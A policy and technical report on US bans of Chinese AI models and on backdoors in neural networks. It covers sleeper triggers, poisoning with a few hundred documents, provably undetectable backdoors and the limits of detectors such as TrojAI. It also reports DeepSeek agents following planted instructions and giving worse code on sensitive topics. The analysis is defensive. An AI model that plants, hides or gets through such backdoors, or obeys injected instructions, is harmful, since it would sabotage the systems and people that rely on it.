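The procurement rules provide only indirect evidence. In June 2026, *Class Deviation* (Office of the Assistant Secretary of War, 2026) created a set of rules called "Prohibited Sources". Its covering memo cites two other laws, one banning contracts with Chinese military companies and the other with firms that share lobbyists with them. Neither that memo nor a revised version issued in July mentions section 1532. The contractor ban doesn't depend on a procurement rule, because the statute addresses contractors directly, but a small subcontractor is more likely to read its contract than a defence act of more than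 3,000 pages.

Under the July memo from the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War, contracting officers must treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for all purposes except the lobbying restriction, which a court had temporarily lifted for the company. This stops the department from signing a contract with Alibaba. It does much less to keep out Alibaba's Qwen models, because a subcontractor can download the weights without any contract between Alibaba and the department.

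Freshfields expects that contractors and their subcontractors will have to certify compliance and will be liable under the False Claims Act if they certify falsely. Section 1513, on AI security, might eventually provide a framework for checking these certifications.

### The DHS order against DeepSeek

A separate ban requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove those companies' products from government systems, though agencies can request exceptions. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed the ban on 24 July 2026, but the Federal Register, the government's official journal, didn't publish it until 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the fullest account.

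The legal basis is the same 2018 law used for the Acronis order. Under it, a council of federal agencies reviews the evidence and recommends whom to exclude. *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) explains that DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The DHS order also exempts civilian agencies' national security systems, so it does not apply to the drone. WilmerHale notes that another section of the 2026 act calls for guidelines to remove DeepSeek from national security systems.

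The notice alleges that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors", according to *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026). The concerns include DeepSeek's servers in China and the Chinese authorities' potential access to sensitive American data. These are good reasons to keep government staff off DeepSeek's app, but they don't apply to a copy of the weights on an agency's own machines, which the order also bans.

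China's foreign ministry responded that the country would "resolutely safeguard" its companies' rights. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to overstretching the concept of national security and politicising technology and trade. That objection fairly describes some trade restrictions, but it doesn't address whether Chinese authorities can get data from DeepSeek's servers. South Korea also restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The same article reports that American businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek privately.

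A standard clause forbids federal contractors from supplying or using products that such an order prohibits, if the order applies to their contract. PilieroMazza explains that contractors must check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders. If DHS didn't post this one there before October, contractors had no way to obey it for its first three months. The National Law Review complains that the clause also doesn't define "use", so it is unclear whether an employee breaks the rule by asking a banned chatbot for help with a federal report.

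### Three hard cases

Both bans clearly apply to DeepSeek's unmodified weights, even when they run on an American server. They are harder to apply to models and software that others have built with DeepSeek's work.

It is unclear whether Section 1532 covers a DeepSeek model that an American company has fine-tuned and sold under a new name. The section covers AI, "or successor artificial intelligence", that DeepSeek developed. The company could argue that it developed the new model itself, and that "successor" means DeepSeek's own later versions. But most of the weights would still be close to DeepSeek's, so a contractor who used the fine-tune would be using DeepSeek's AI in a fairly literal sense. The DHS order is clearer because it extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

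That phrase is unclear in other cases because the order doesn't define it. In software, an implementation is usually code that carries out a method. DeepSeek has published code for running large models efficiently, and vLLM, a popular open-source inference engine, can use some of it. A product that runs an American model on vLLM might therefore count as developed using a DeepSeek implementation. So might a payroll program written with a DeepSeek model as a coding assistant. DHS probably didn't intend to ban either, but a contractor can't be sure.

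The two texts also differ on distilled models. If an American laboratory trains a model from random weights on answers from DeepSeek's R1, section 1532 probably allows it, since DeepSeek didn't develop it. The DHS order probably bans it, if running R1 to produce training data counts as using an implementation. Both texts ban the small Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, because DeepSeek developed them, even though their starting weights came from Meta, an American company.

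A library with one Chinese maintainer falls outside both texts, unless DeepSeek or High Flyer has some part in it, because an individual isn't an AI company and an ordinary code library isn't AI. Under the 2022 memo on open-source software, managers of defence programmes should already consider foreign influence on a project, but they don't have to reject the project.

| Component | Section 1532 | DHS order |
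|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's weights on an American server | Banned | Banned |
| American fine-tune of a DeepSeek model | Probably banned | Banned |
| American fine-tune of Qwen or Kimi | Allowed, unless the Secretary issues guidance that covers it | Not covered |
| Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers | Banned | Banned |
| American model trained from scratch on R1's answers | Probably allowed | Probably banned |
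| Library with one Chinese maintainer | Allowed | Not covered |

The entries marked "probably" are interpretations of the wording, and an agency or court could interpret it differently. The third row matters most for defence suppliers because it includes products such as Cursor's Composer 2, an American coding model built on Kimi. If the Secretary issued guidance against Kimi's developer, the contractor ban would raise the same question about fine-tunes of Kimi as it does about fine-tunes of DeepSeek.

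### The House report on Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. They found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is "hard to track". Companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model without disclosing where it came from.

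The committees examined Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Airbnb's Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, and a fine-tuned model summarises the company's support cases, which number roughly 250,000. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had neither paid a Chinese developer nor had a commercial agreement with one.

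This makes it hard to measure such use from outside. A customs or payment record can reveal a purchase of Huawei equipment, but a free download leaves no such record, so the committees had to ask the companies for documents and briefings. They call the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", so these are good evidence that large companies use the models, but not of how many do. None of the three companies makes weapons, although a defence contractor's programmers might well use Cursor.

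The report is also a political document by two Republican chairmen. The press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), has a headline about China trying to get American companies "addicted". Both chairmen compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is apt in that cheap, useful technology can spread before anyone decides whether to trust it. It is weaker on dependence, because network equipment carries live traffic and needs the maker's updates, whereas a company can run downloaded weights indefinitely without contacting the developer.

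Still, a company that wants newer versions depends on the developer. The committees note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A defence programme with a long service life would have to plan for such limits even if it trusted the weights completely.

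The report also shows that section 1532 bans little by itself. The developer Zhipu is a covered company because it is on the Entity List, and the US standards institute NIST has identified its newest model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. A defence contractor could still use that model unless the Secretary issued guidance or some other rule forbade it.

### Russian maintainers in American defence software

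Concern about contributors predates the bans on models. In May 2025 the American security company Hunted Labs reported on easyjson, a library that converts data to and from JSON, a common text format. Its maintainers worked for VK, a Russian internet company whose chief executive is under US sanctions. Hunted Labs traced the library into software used across American government and industry, including Kubernetes, which some F-16s run. This doesn't establish that the aircraft's version contained easyjson.

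In August 2025 Hunted Labs reported on fast-glob, a JavaScript tool that finds files whose names match a pattern. The tool had about 79 million downloads a week and was part of more than 30 pre-built software packages at the Defense Department. Its only maintainer, Denis Malinochkin, worked for the Russian technology company Yandex and lived in Russia.

Hunted Labs found no malicious code and reported no known vulnerability in either project. Malinochkin told The Register that nobody had ever asked for hidden changes to fast-glob. The reports concerned future risk, because a maintainer in Russia may find it hard to refuse the security services.

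This is a real risk, but much of it comes from the project having only one maintainer. The Event-Stream attack did not require government backing, and nobody has publicly established who was behind the xz attack. A programme worried about fast-glob can stay on a fixed version and review each update before installing it. It could also pay for a second maintainer in another country, which would help every other user. It could replace the library, but the replacement might be newer, less tested and equally dependent on one overworked volunteer.

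### From foreign control to exclusion

The argument for excluding a component because of foreign control needs several premises:

1. A hostile government can make the developer alter the component.
2. The alteration could do harm in the way the programme uses the component.
3. The programme's checks would probably miss it.
4. Components from elsewhere are safer.
5. The programme can replace the component at an acceptable cost.
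6. The government can tell which components the ban covers.

The claim that a government can compel developers to help it is well supported for Chinese companies, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The law doesn't show that any developer has received such an order, but armed forces normally plan for what an opponent can do, because intentions may change during a weapon's decades of service. Pressure on a developer can affect later releases, but it can't alter weights that a programme has already downloaded and stored with their hash.

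The usual objection to the second premise is that the weights can be run offline. This largely answers the concern about spying, because a model on a drone without an outside connection can't send pictures to Beijing, and Chinese officials can't read its data from a server in Hangzhou. Sabotage doesn't need a connection, however, because a backdoor would do its harm on the drone itself. Offline use therefore removes most of the reason to ban a document summariser, but not a targeting model.

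The premise that checks can miss problems is stronger for models than for libraries. A reviewer can read the code of a library such as fast-glob, but the House committees warn that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Good test results therefore can't rule out such differences, though the same could be true of any country's models.

Origin is a much less reliable guide to flaws than the bans suggest. Suppose a programme uses 1,000 components, 50 of them from hostile countries. Suppose also that 1 in 100 of those 50 contains something harmful that someone planted, against 1 in 1,000 of the rest:

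*expected harmful components from hostile countries = 50 × 0.01 = 0.5*

*expected harmful components from elsewhere = 950 × 0.001 = 0.95*

In this example, foreign components are ten times as risky, but banning them would remove only about a third of the harmful components. The best argument for a ban is still that some attacks do more harm than others. A criminal who hijacks a library probably wants passwords or cryptocurrency, while a foreign intelligence service might want the drone to fail in a war. If one successful attack of the second kind did as much harm as a hundred of the first, the case for a ban would be much stronger, but nobody has good figures for these risks or harms.

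Whether replacements are available depends on the kind of model. The House committees found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative to Chinese models "at the price and performance the market demands". Efforts in Congress to promote American models also suggest that good substitutes are scarce. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, two senior House Republicans asked the president to support cheap American models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

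But a defence ministry can pay more than a food delivery company, and it can accept a somewhat less capable language model from Google, Nvidia or another non-Chinese developer. The objection is even weaker for a small object detector, because training one is cheap compared with building a drone. The main cost would be repeating the fine-tuning and the tests.

Current policy does least to secure the last premise. A ban on named developers gives a supplier a reason to hide a model's ancestry, and tests of descent would catch only some cases. A ban would work better if contractors had to declare the base model, or admit they didn't know it, and if the department sometimes compared the weights.

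Together, these points make a fairly good case for excluding base models from hostile countries in weapons, where sabotage could kill people and replacements are affordable. The case for excluding an ordinary library is poor when reviewers can read its code. Section 1532 doesn't make this distinction. It bans DeepSeek even for drafting routine contract documents, but does not by itself prohibit a targeting system built on Qwen.

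For national security systems, which include equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, senior department officials can also tell a contractor to exclude a particular subcontractor. They must first have a risk assessment and find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. This power is more selective than a ban by name and requires someone to examine the actual system, but it is slower. It also covers only sources in a procurement, and the publisher of a free model may not be a subcontractor.

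### The "supply chain risk" label and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic, an American company, a supply chain risk after a dispute over its terms of use. Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* advised contractors to list every use of Anthropic's technology in their federal work, subcontracts and commercial operations, and to plan how to work without it.

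The department's procurement rules define a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. A supplier that openly refuses certain uses doesn't obviously fit this definition, though a military that depends on the supplier has reason to worry about losing access. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reported on 25 September that Anthropic's challenge had failed, and that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

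According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, the federal appeals court in Washington relied on a broad reading of the 2018 supply chain security law, the same law behind the DeepSeek order. When a company is excluded under this law, contractors therefore can't assume that the government suspects foreign control or a problem with the company's models, but they still have to stop using the models where the order applies.

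## Backdoors in model weights and training data

The best reason to keep a hostile country's base models out of weapons is that their developer could train them to fail in response to a chosen trigger. This kind of backdoor requires no malicious code, so file scanners would not detect it. A domestic model can have the same problem if outsiders corrupt its training data.

### Why weights are harder to read than code

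A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. In the drone example, the trigger is a marking on a vehicle's roof. The detector finds unmarked vehicles as well as any other detector does but draws no box around a marked one.

To ignore a vehicle with a certain roof marking, an ordinary program would need an instruction such as "if the roof has this marking, skip the vehicle". A programmer could disguise the instruction, but a reviewer who found it could work out what it did. The detector instead has 11.2 million weights, most of which help to recognise many different things, and its reaction to the marking may be spread over thousands of them as tiny adjustments. A reviewer cannot interpret a change in one weight from 0.4127 to 0.4131 on its own, because the weight's effect depends on the picture and on all the other weights.

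Testing every possible marking is also infeasible. An 8 × 8 grid of black and white squares has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible patterns. At a million patterns a second, testing them all would take more than 580,000 years. Real backdoors often react to rough copies of the trigger, so a search would need fewer attempts than this. But ordinary test pictures contain nothing like the marking, so the detector's test score does not reveal the backdoor.

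A dishonest publisher can plant a backdoor during training, and someone with access to the finished file can edit the weights. An outsider can try data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something its developer didn't intend.

### BadNets

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced backdoors in neural networks. They trained a classifier of American traffic signs to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs when they had a small sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%, so a customer who checked only accuracy would have accepted the model.

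The researchers then retrained the classifier to recognise Swedish signs, as a user might after downloading it. Its accuracy was still 25% lower on average when the trigger was in the picture. They retrained only the last layers, which left the earlier layers as the attacker had trained them. The drone's subcontractor might adjust every layer, which could weaken a backdoor more. BadNets therefore shows that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning for a new task, but does not show that backdoors usually do.

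### How few poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, larger models would be safer, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more than most attackers could supply. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

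The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens per weight. Each dataset included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of clean data. They trained each of the resulting 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

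With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, that is a share of

*420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%*

Poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger produced the same pattern.

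The result is strong for the behaviour tested, but producing gibberish is easy to learn. A backdoor that inserts a subtle flaw into a program might need many more examples. The largest model was also small by current standards, and nobody has shown publicly that 250 documents would be enough for a model a hundred times larger. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset and past the developer's filters.

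### Why nobody can check all the training data

A reviewer who looked at one picture a second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost 700 years to see all five billion pictures in the LAION-5B dataset.

Checking a sample of the training data doesn't help much against a small attack. If documents in the 13-billion-weight model's dataset averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 260 million of them. A team that read a million at random would expect to find about one of the 250 poisoned documents. A page of gibberish would be easy to notice, but researchers have also built "clean-label" attacks on image classifiers, in which every poisoned picture looks normal and has the correct label.

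Web data can also change after someone has selected it. LAION's datasets consist of captions and links to pictures, which each developer downloads separately. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the pictures in an earlier LAION dataset, or about 40,000.

Good records make some of these problems manageable. The most useful records for each picture are its source, collection date, hash, and who labelled it. For each training run, the developer should record the exact dataset version and the filters applied. The hashes would reveal whether someone swapped a picture after collection, but they would also raise false alarms whenever a website resized its images. If someone later finds a poisoned picture, the developer can look up which models were trained on it.

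The subcontractor's own dataset is much easier to check. One person could inspect all 6,400 aerial pictures in about five weeks, at two minutes each, and a second person could independently label a portion to catch mistakes or sabotage.

### TrojAI

In 2020, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began TrojAI, a programme to find out whether a buyer can detect a backdoor in a finished model without the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) gives the programme's final results. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams practised on some of the models and then submitted detection software, which NIST ran on models the teams had never seen.

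The teams settled on two main methods, weight analysis and trigger inversion. In weight analysis, the team looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. The simplest version is to train a classifier on the weights of many models already known to be clean or backdoored. In trigger inversion, software adds a small patch to clean pictures and gradually adjusts it until the detector makes a mistake an attacker might want. If one small patch causes that mistake on almost every picture, the model probably has a backdoor.

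This table gives the best trigger inversion results for some of the tasks, as AUC scores (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect):

| Task | Date of the round | Models in the test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Answering questions about a text | September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
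| Object detection | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Recognising Android malware | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Recognising botnet traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The object detection rounds are the closest to the drone. In the first, weight analysis did as well as trigger inversion, with an AUC of 0.96. In the second, it fell to 0.52, close to chance, while trigger inversion still reached 0.93. The first round had only two model designs and one dataset, while the second had several of each, so the weight classifier had probably learned what backdoors look like in only one narrow family of models.

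Trigger inversion also suits the drone programme better because it doesn't need to be trained on a large collection of similar models. Several earlier tools took about 50 hours to scan each object detector, but ODSCAN, from the team at Purdue University, takes a few hundred seconds. ODSCAN assumes that the trigger is a patch, which is reasonable for a trigger that an enemy has to paint on a vehicle.

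Detectors built for one task often failed on another, and sometimes on a new version of the same task. NIST tested detectors from three image classification rounds on models from the other rounds. Some did well only on their own round, though one team's later entries also worked on an earlier round.

Detection software also had trouble with weak backdoors. The language model round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and software from four teams got a perfect score. When the evaluators tried that software on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst of the four did no better than guessing. Weak backdoors made much less difference in a round on question answering. A weak backdoor can still be worth planting, since a marking that hid half the vehicles in a convoy would be very useful to an enemy.

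False alarms arose partly because clean models can accidentally contain something like a backdoor. If most training images of cows show them on grass, a model may rely on the grass to recognise them. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural Trojans". An enemy could exploit one in the drone detector without access to its training, so the programme should want to know about it even if nobody planted it.

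The report's summary calls large language models "a security crisis" and calls traditional detection methods obsolete for them. The perfect scores in the table seem to contradict this, but they come from only 12 test models with fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses. They are good evidence about simple backdoors in models of that size, but weak evidence about subtler ones.

### Scanning open-weight language models

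A language model can reveal a backdoor in a way an object detector can't, by repeating text it was trained on. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on three findings:

- Backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. With the right prompts, they repeat fragments of them, sometimes including the trigger.
- A trigger dominates the model's processing of a prompt and makes its output much more predictable.
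- Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner first gets the model to produce memorised text. It then picks out suspicious fragments, tries them as triggers and ranks them by how strongly the model shows signs of a backdoor. It needs no further training and no prior knowledge of what the backdoor does.

Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the detection figures. Where the backdoor produced a fixed response, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small number, though. If the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would still pass 13 in a row about one time in twenty:

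*0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055*

The scanner was less reliable when the backdoor made a model write insecure code, because that output varies. Microsoft hasn't tried the scanner on models that process images, so it is no help with the drone detector, but it would be more useful for an open-weight model that sifts intercepted text.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied a harder version of the problem in *ToxScreen*, where the defender knows which behaviour to worry about but has no training data and no clean version of the model. They built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Three methods that gradually adjust a prompt never recovered the planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are prompts that overcome a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

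Testing about 24,000 possible triggers one by one identified the right one wherever the backdoor was effective. But the researchers had included the planted trigger among the candidates and placed each candidate where the trigger had been during training. The test therefore shows that a defender can recognise a trigger after guessing it, which is easier than making the guess. Some of the backdoors had no trigger phrase and made the model hostile whenever a particular person came up. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, though a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak deserves suspicion.

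A method that fails to find a working trigger can still give an analyst a hint about where to look. In a model whose trigger was a deployment marker, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) pointed to phrases about deployment, although none of them activated the backdoor.

Some backdoors can now be found by inspecting a model's weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the models. The models were of two small designs, and an attacker who knew the method could train a model to defeat it.

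### Backdoors that no test can find

In theory, a developer can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves two versions of this result under standard cryptographic assumptions, such as that digital signatures are infeasible to forge.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two kinds of backdoor that a developer can plant. The first can be added to any model, but it is undetectable only to testers who cannot look inside the model. It works like a signature check: someone with the secret key can alter an input so that it passes, and nobody else can feasibly find such an input by trying. The second is undetectable even to testers who have the weights and all the training data, but it applies only to certain learning methods that build on randomly generated features. The developer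 plants it by tampering with the randomness used to generate those features.

Testing can still be useful, because the backdoors in TrojAI and in Microsoft's study were detectable, and a saboteur might well use an ordinary one. The stronger proof doesn't cover object detectors like the drone's. A painted marking would also be a poor way to deliver a signature, because the camera sees it from different heights and angles, often blurred. The proofs are about finding backdoors and don't show whether a programme could remove one without finding it first.

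Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, adds a limit on the attacker. If the secret reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, the backdoor can't have this kind of protection. The argument is fairly simple:

1. Training on the labelled examples produces a model that can tell triggered inputs from ordinary ones.
2. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that does this too.
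3. If the trigger rule were too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own training would have failed.

Experiments on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. However, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and the drone programme has none until an attack happens. After a few losses, the programme might photograph enough marked vehicles to work out what the detector reacts to.

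A dishonest developer may be harder to catch than an outsider who only poisons data. A programme can't rely on tests to make up for not knowing who trained its base model.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

Nobody has publicly shown that a major Chinese open-weight model contains a deliberate backdoor. However, tests have found differences in behaviour that people sometimes cite as evidence of sabotage.

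In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body within NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work as agents running on American frontier models. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

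The first two results matter a good deal for a military assistant, because an enemy could plant instructions in the text it reads. But the simplest explanation for them is that DeepSeek put less work into safety training. The political answers are more likely to be deliberate, since Chinese law regulates what chatbots may say, but they are censorship rather than sabotage of a user's system.

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike published a result that looks more like a backdoor. When its researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs, 19% had security flaws if the request contained no politically sensitive words, and 27.2% did if it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. The location shouldn't affect the quality of the code, much as a roof marking shouldn't affect whether a model detects a truck.

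CrowdStrike suggested that this behaviour might be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and didn't accuse DeepSeek of planting it. The results fit that explanation better than sabotage, because a saboteur would probably want a larger effect and a trigger that researchers were less likely to try. A flaw that appeared almost every time under a narrow condition, and that a particular attacker could use, would be stronger evidence of intent. Training records or a witness would be stronger still.

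A US government body and an American security company both have some stake in such findings, but others can download the same weights and repeat the tests. The results are more than a year old and apply to particular versions. For a programme deciding whether to use a model, the size of a flaw matters more than its cause. Intent matters more for predicting what else might be wrong, because broad testing is likely to find accidental flaws, while deliberate ones are designed to escape it.

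### What a programme can do

The drone programme could train a detector from scratch on pictures it controls instead of using the base model. This would avoid any backdoor in Street Detector 1.0 and is affordable for a small model, but the programme would probably need many more than 6,400 pictures. It would also still have to trust its own annotators and the libraries it trains with. If it used its own data only to fine-tune the base model, it would protect the new data, but any risk from the base model's history would remain.

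Retraining on clean data may weaken a backdoor, but nobody can predict by how much. The backdoor in BadNets partly survived retraining, and the one in Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment faded slowly. Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models. More aggressive removal methods can damage the model. In one TrojAI test on image classifiers, removing suspect weights left the attack working 24% of the time and reduced the accuracy of models that had never been backdoored to 51%. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem.

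Testing in realistic conditions is useful mainly for finding natural flaws. If 1 vehicle in 1,000 has a feature that confuses the detector, a test with about 3,000 vehicles has a 95% chance of including at least one such vehicle. A saboteur would choose a marking that no vehicle has before the war, so ordinary test flights would not reveal it, however many were flown. The programme should therefore add trigger inversion to its acceptance tests, preferably with more than one tool, because TrojAI found that combining software from different teams worked better than using one team's alone.

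Runtime monitoring checks a model while it operates. One TrojAI team compared a classifier's internal signals for each picture with those for 300 reference pictures and corrected the signals that looked wrong. This cut the attack success rate to 7% and kept accuracy on ordinary pictures at 96% or more. The team had trained its tool on 288 classifiers, half of them with patch triggers, so the tool might do worse against an unfamiliar trigger. In another test, attacks succeeded 29% of the time when the reference pictures came from a different setting, compared with about 18% otherwise. A drone programme would need reference pictures from the places where its drones fly.

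Monitoring also looks promising for language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a simple monitor that detected when specially built backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, even though its developers hadn't shown it the trigger. It is unclear whether the monitor would work on a backdoor designed to evade it.

A second, independent detector is probably the best protection for the drone. Suppose the backdoored detector misses 95% of marked vehicles, and an unrelated detector misses 15% of all vehicles, marked or not. If the drone reports whatever either of them finds, and their misses are independent, the share of marked vehicles it overlooks is

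*0.95 × 0.15 ≈ 14%*

Running both detectors takes more computing and produces more false alarms, since the drone reports both detectors' mistakes. If its computer cannot run both on every frame, it could run the second detector on one frame per second, or the ground station could check the video after the flight. The real figure would be somewhat worse than 14%, because fog and camouflage affect both detectors.

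Almost all of this benefit depends on the two detectors having different origins. If the second supplier had also fine-tuned Street Detector 1.0, both detectors might ignore the same marking. The programme should compare the detectors' weights for signs of a common base model. It should also ask both suppliers which public datasets they used, because comparing weights can't reveal that they trained on the same poisoned pictures.

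## Safety certification of components with unknown history

The drone detector could pass every security check and still be dangerous, because it might mistake a bus for a military truck if its makers trained it badly. Security authorization deals mainly with attackers, while safety certification covers whether a system could kill or injure people by accident. Safety engineers have long had rules for software that arrives without a development record. These rules work tolerably well for small libraries but badly for pretrained models.

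### Software of unknown pedigree

Engineers call a component with an unknown history software of unknown pedigree, or SOUP (the P can also stand for provenance). In IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, the term covers generally available software that was not developed for medical devices, as well as older software without adequate development records. PyTorch therefore counts as SOUP when a company uses it in a medical scanner, no matter how carefully PyTorch was developed.

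Tests cover only a tiny share of the situations a system will meet, so safety standards also require evidence of how developers built the software, such as written requirements, independent reviews, and links from each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it. Careful development plausibly leaves fewer faults, but nobody can convert a given amount of care into a failure rate, and DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, gives no method for doing so.

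### How the main standards admit reused software

The aviation software standard DO-178C has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. Reused software has to meet the same objectives as new software. If the records are missing, engineers can reverse engineer the requirements and design from the code, then review and test the code against them. A company can also offer service history, meaning many hours of relevant use with good problem reports and few changes. Armed forces usually certify their own aircraft, but they often use DO-178C.

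IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, offers three routes for accepting existing software. The first applies if the developer followed the standard originally. The second, "proven in use", requires documented experience of one specific version in similar conditions. In the third, an assessor examines the software after development, including whether functions the system doesn't need could interfere with those it does.

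The car safety standard ISO 26262 lets a company qualify an existing component by specifying what it must do, testing it (including its response to faults) and listing its known errors. The standard also accepts evidence from past use, known as a proven-in-use argument. At the strictest level, this evidence must show with 70% confidence that relevant incidents occur less than once per billion hours, which requires about 1.2 billion hours of use without an incident. A million cars driven 400 hours a year would reach that total in three years, while a thousand drones flown 400 hours a year would take 3,000 years.

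IEC 62304 is more permissive because it doesn't require the manufacturer to reconstruct the component's development record. The manufacturer states what it needs from the software of unknown provenance (SOUP), records the exact version, reads the published list of known faults and considers what would happen if the component failed.

Britain's Def Stan 00-055 covers software and programmable chips in defence equipment. Its 1997 issue required contractors to reverse engineer missing records for previously developed software, but allowed less of this work if the software had a good service history. The current approach relies more on recognised civil standards and on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

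| Standard | What can replace a missing record | Difficulty with a pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Reverse-engineered requirements and design, service history | Nobody can work out the requirements from the weights |
| IEC 61508 | Experience with a fixed version, or a later assessment | Experience on city streets is weak evidence about a battlefield |
| ISO 26262 | Qualification for a stated use, or incident-free hours | Military fleets are too small |
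| IEC 62304 | Stated needs, known faults, risk analysis | Few publishers list a model's known faults |
| Def Stan 00-055 | A safety case that justifies the gaps | The argument has little to draw on except tests |

Service history can mislead even when the records are excellent. The Ariane 5 rocket reused navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4. On its first flight in 1996, the new rocket's higher horizontal speed produced a number too large for the 16 bits reserved for it. The navigation units shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

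### Why a pretrained model doesn't fit

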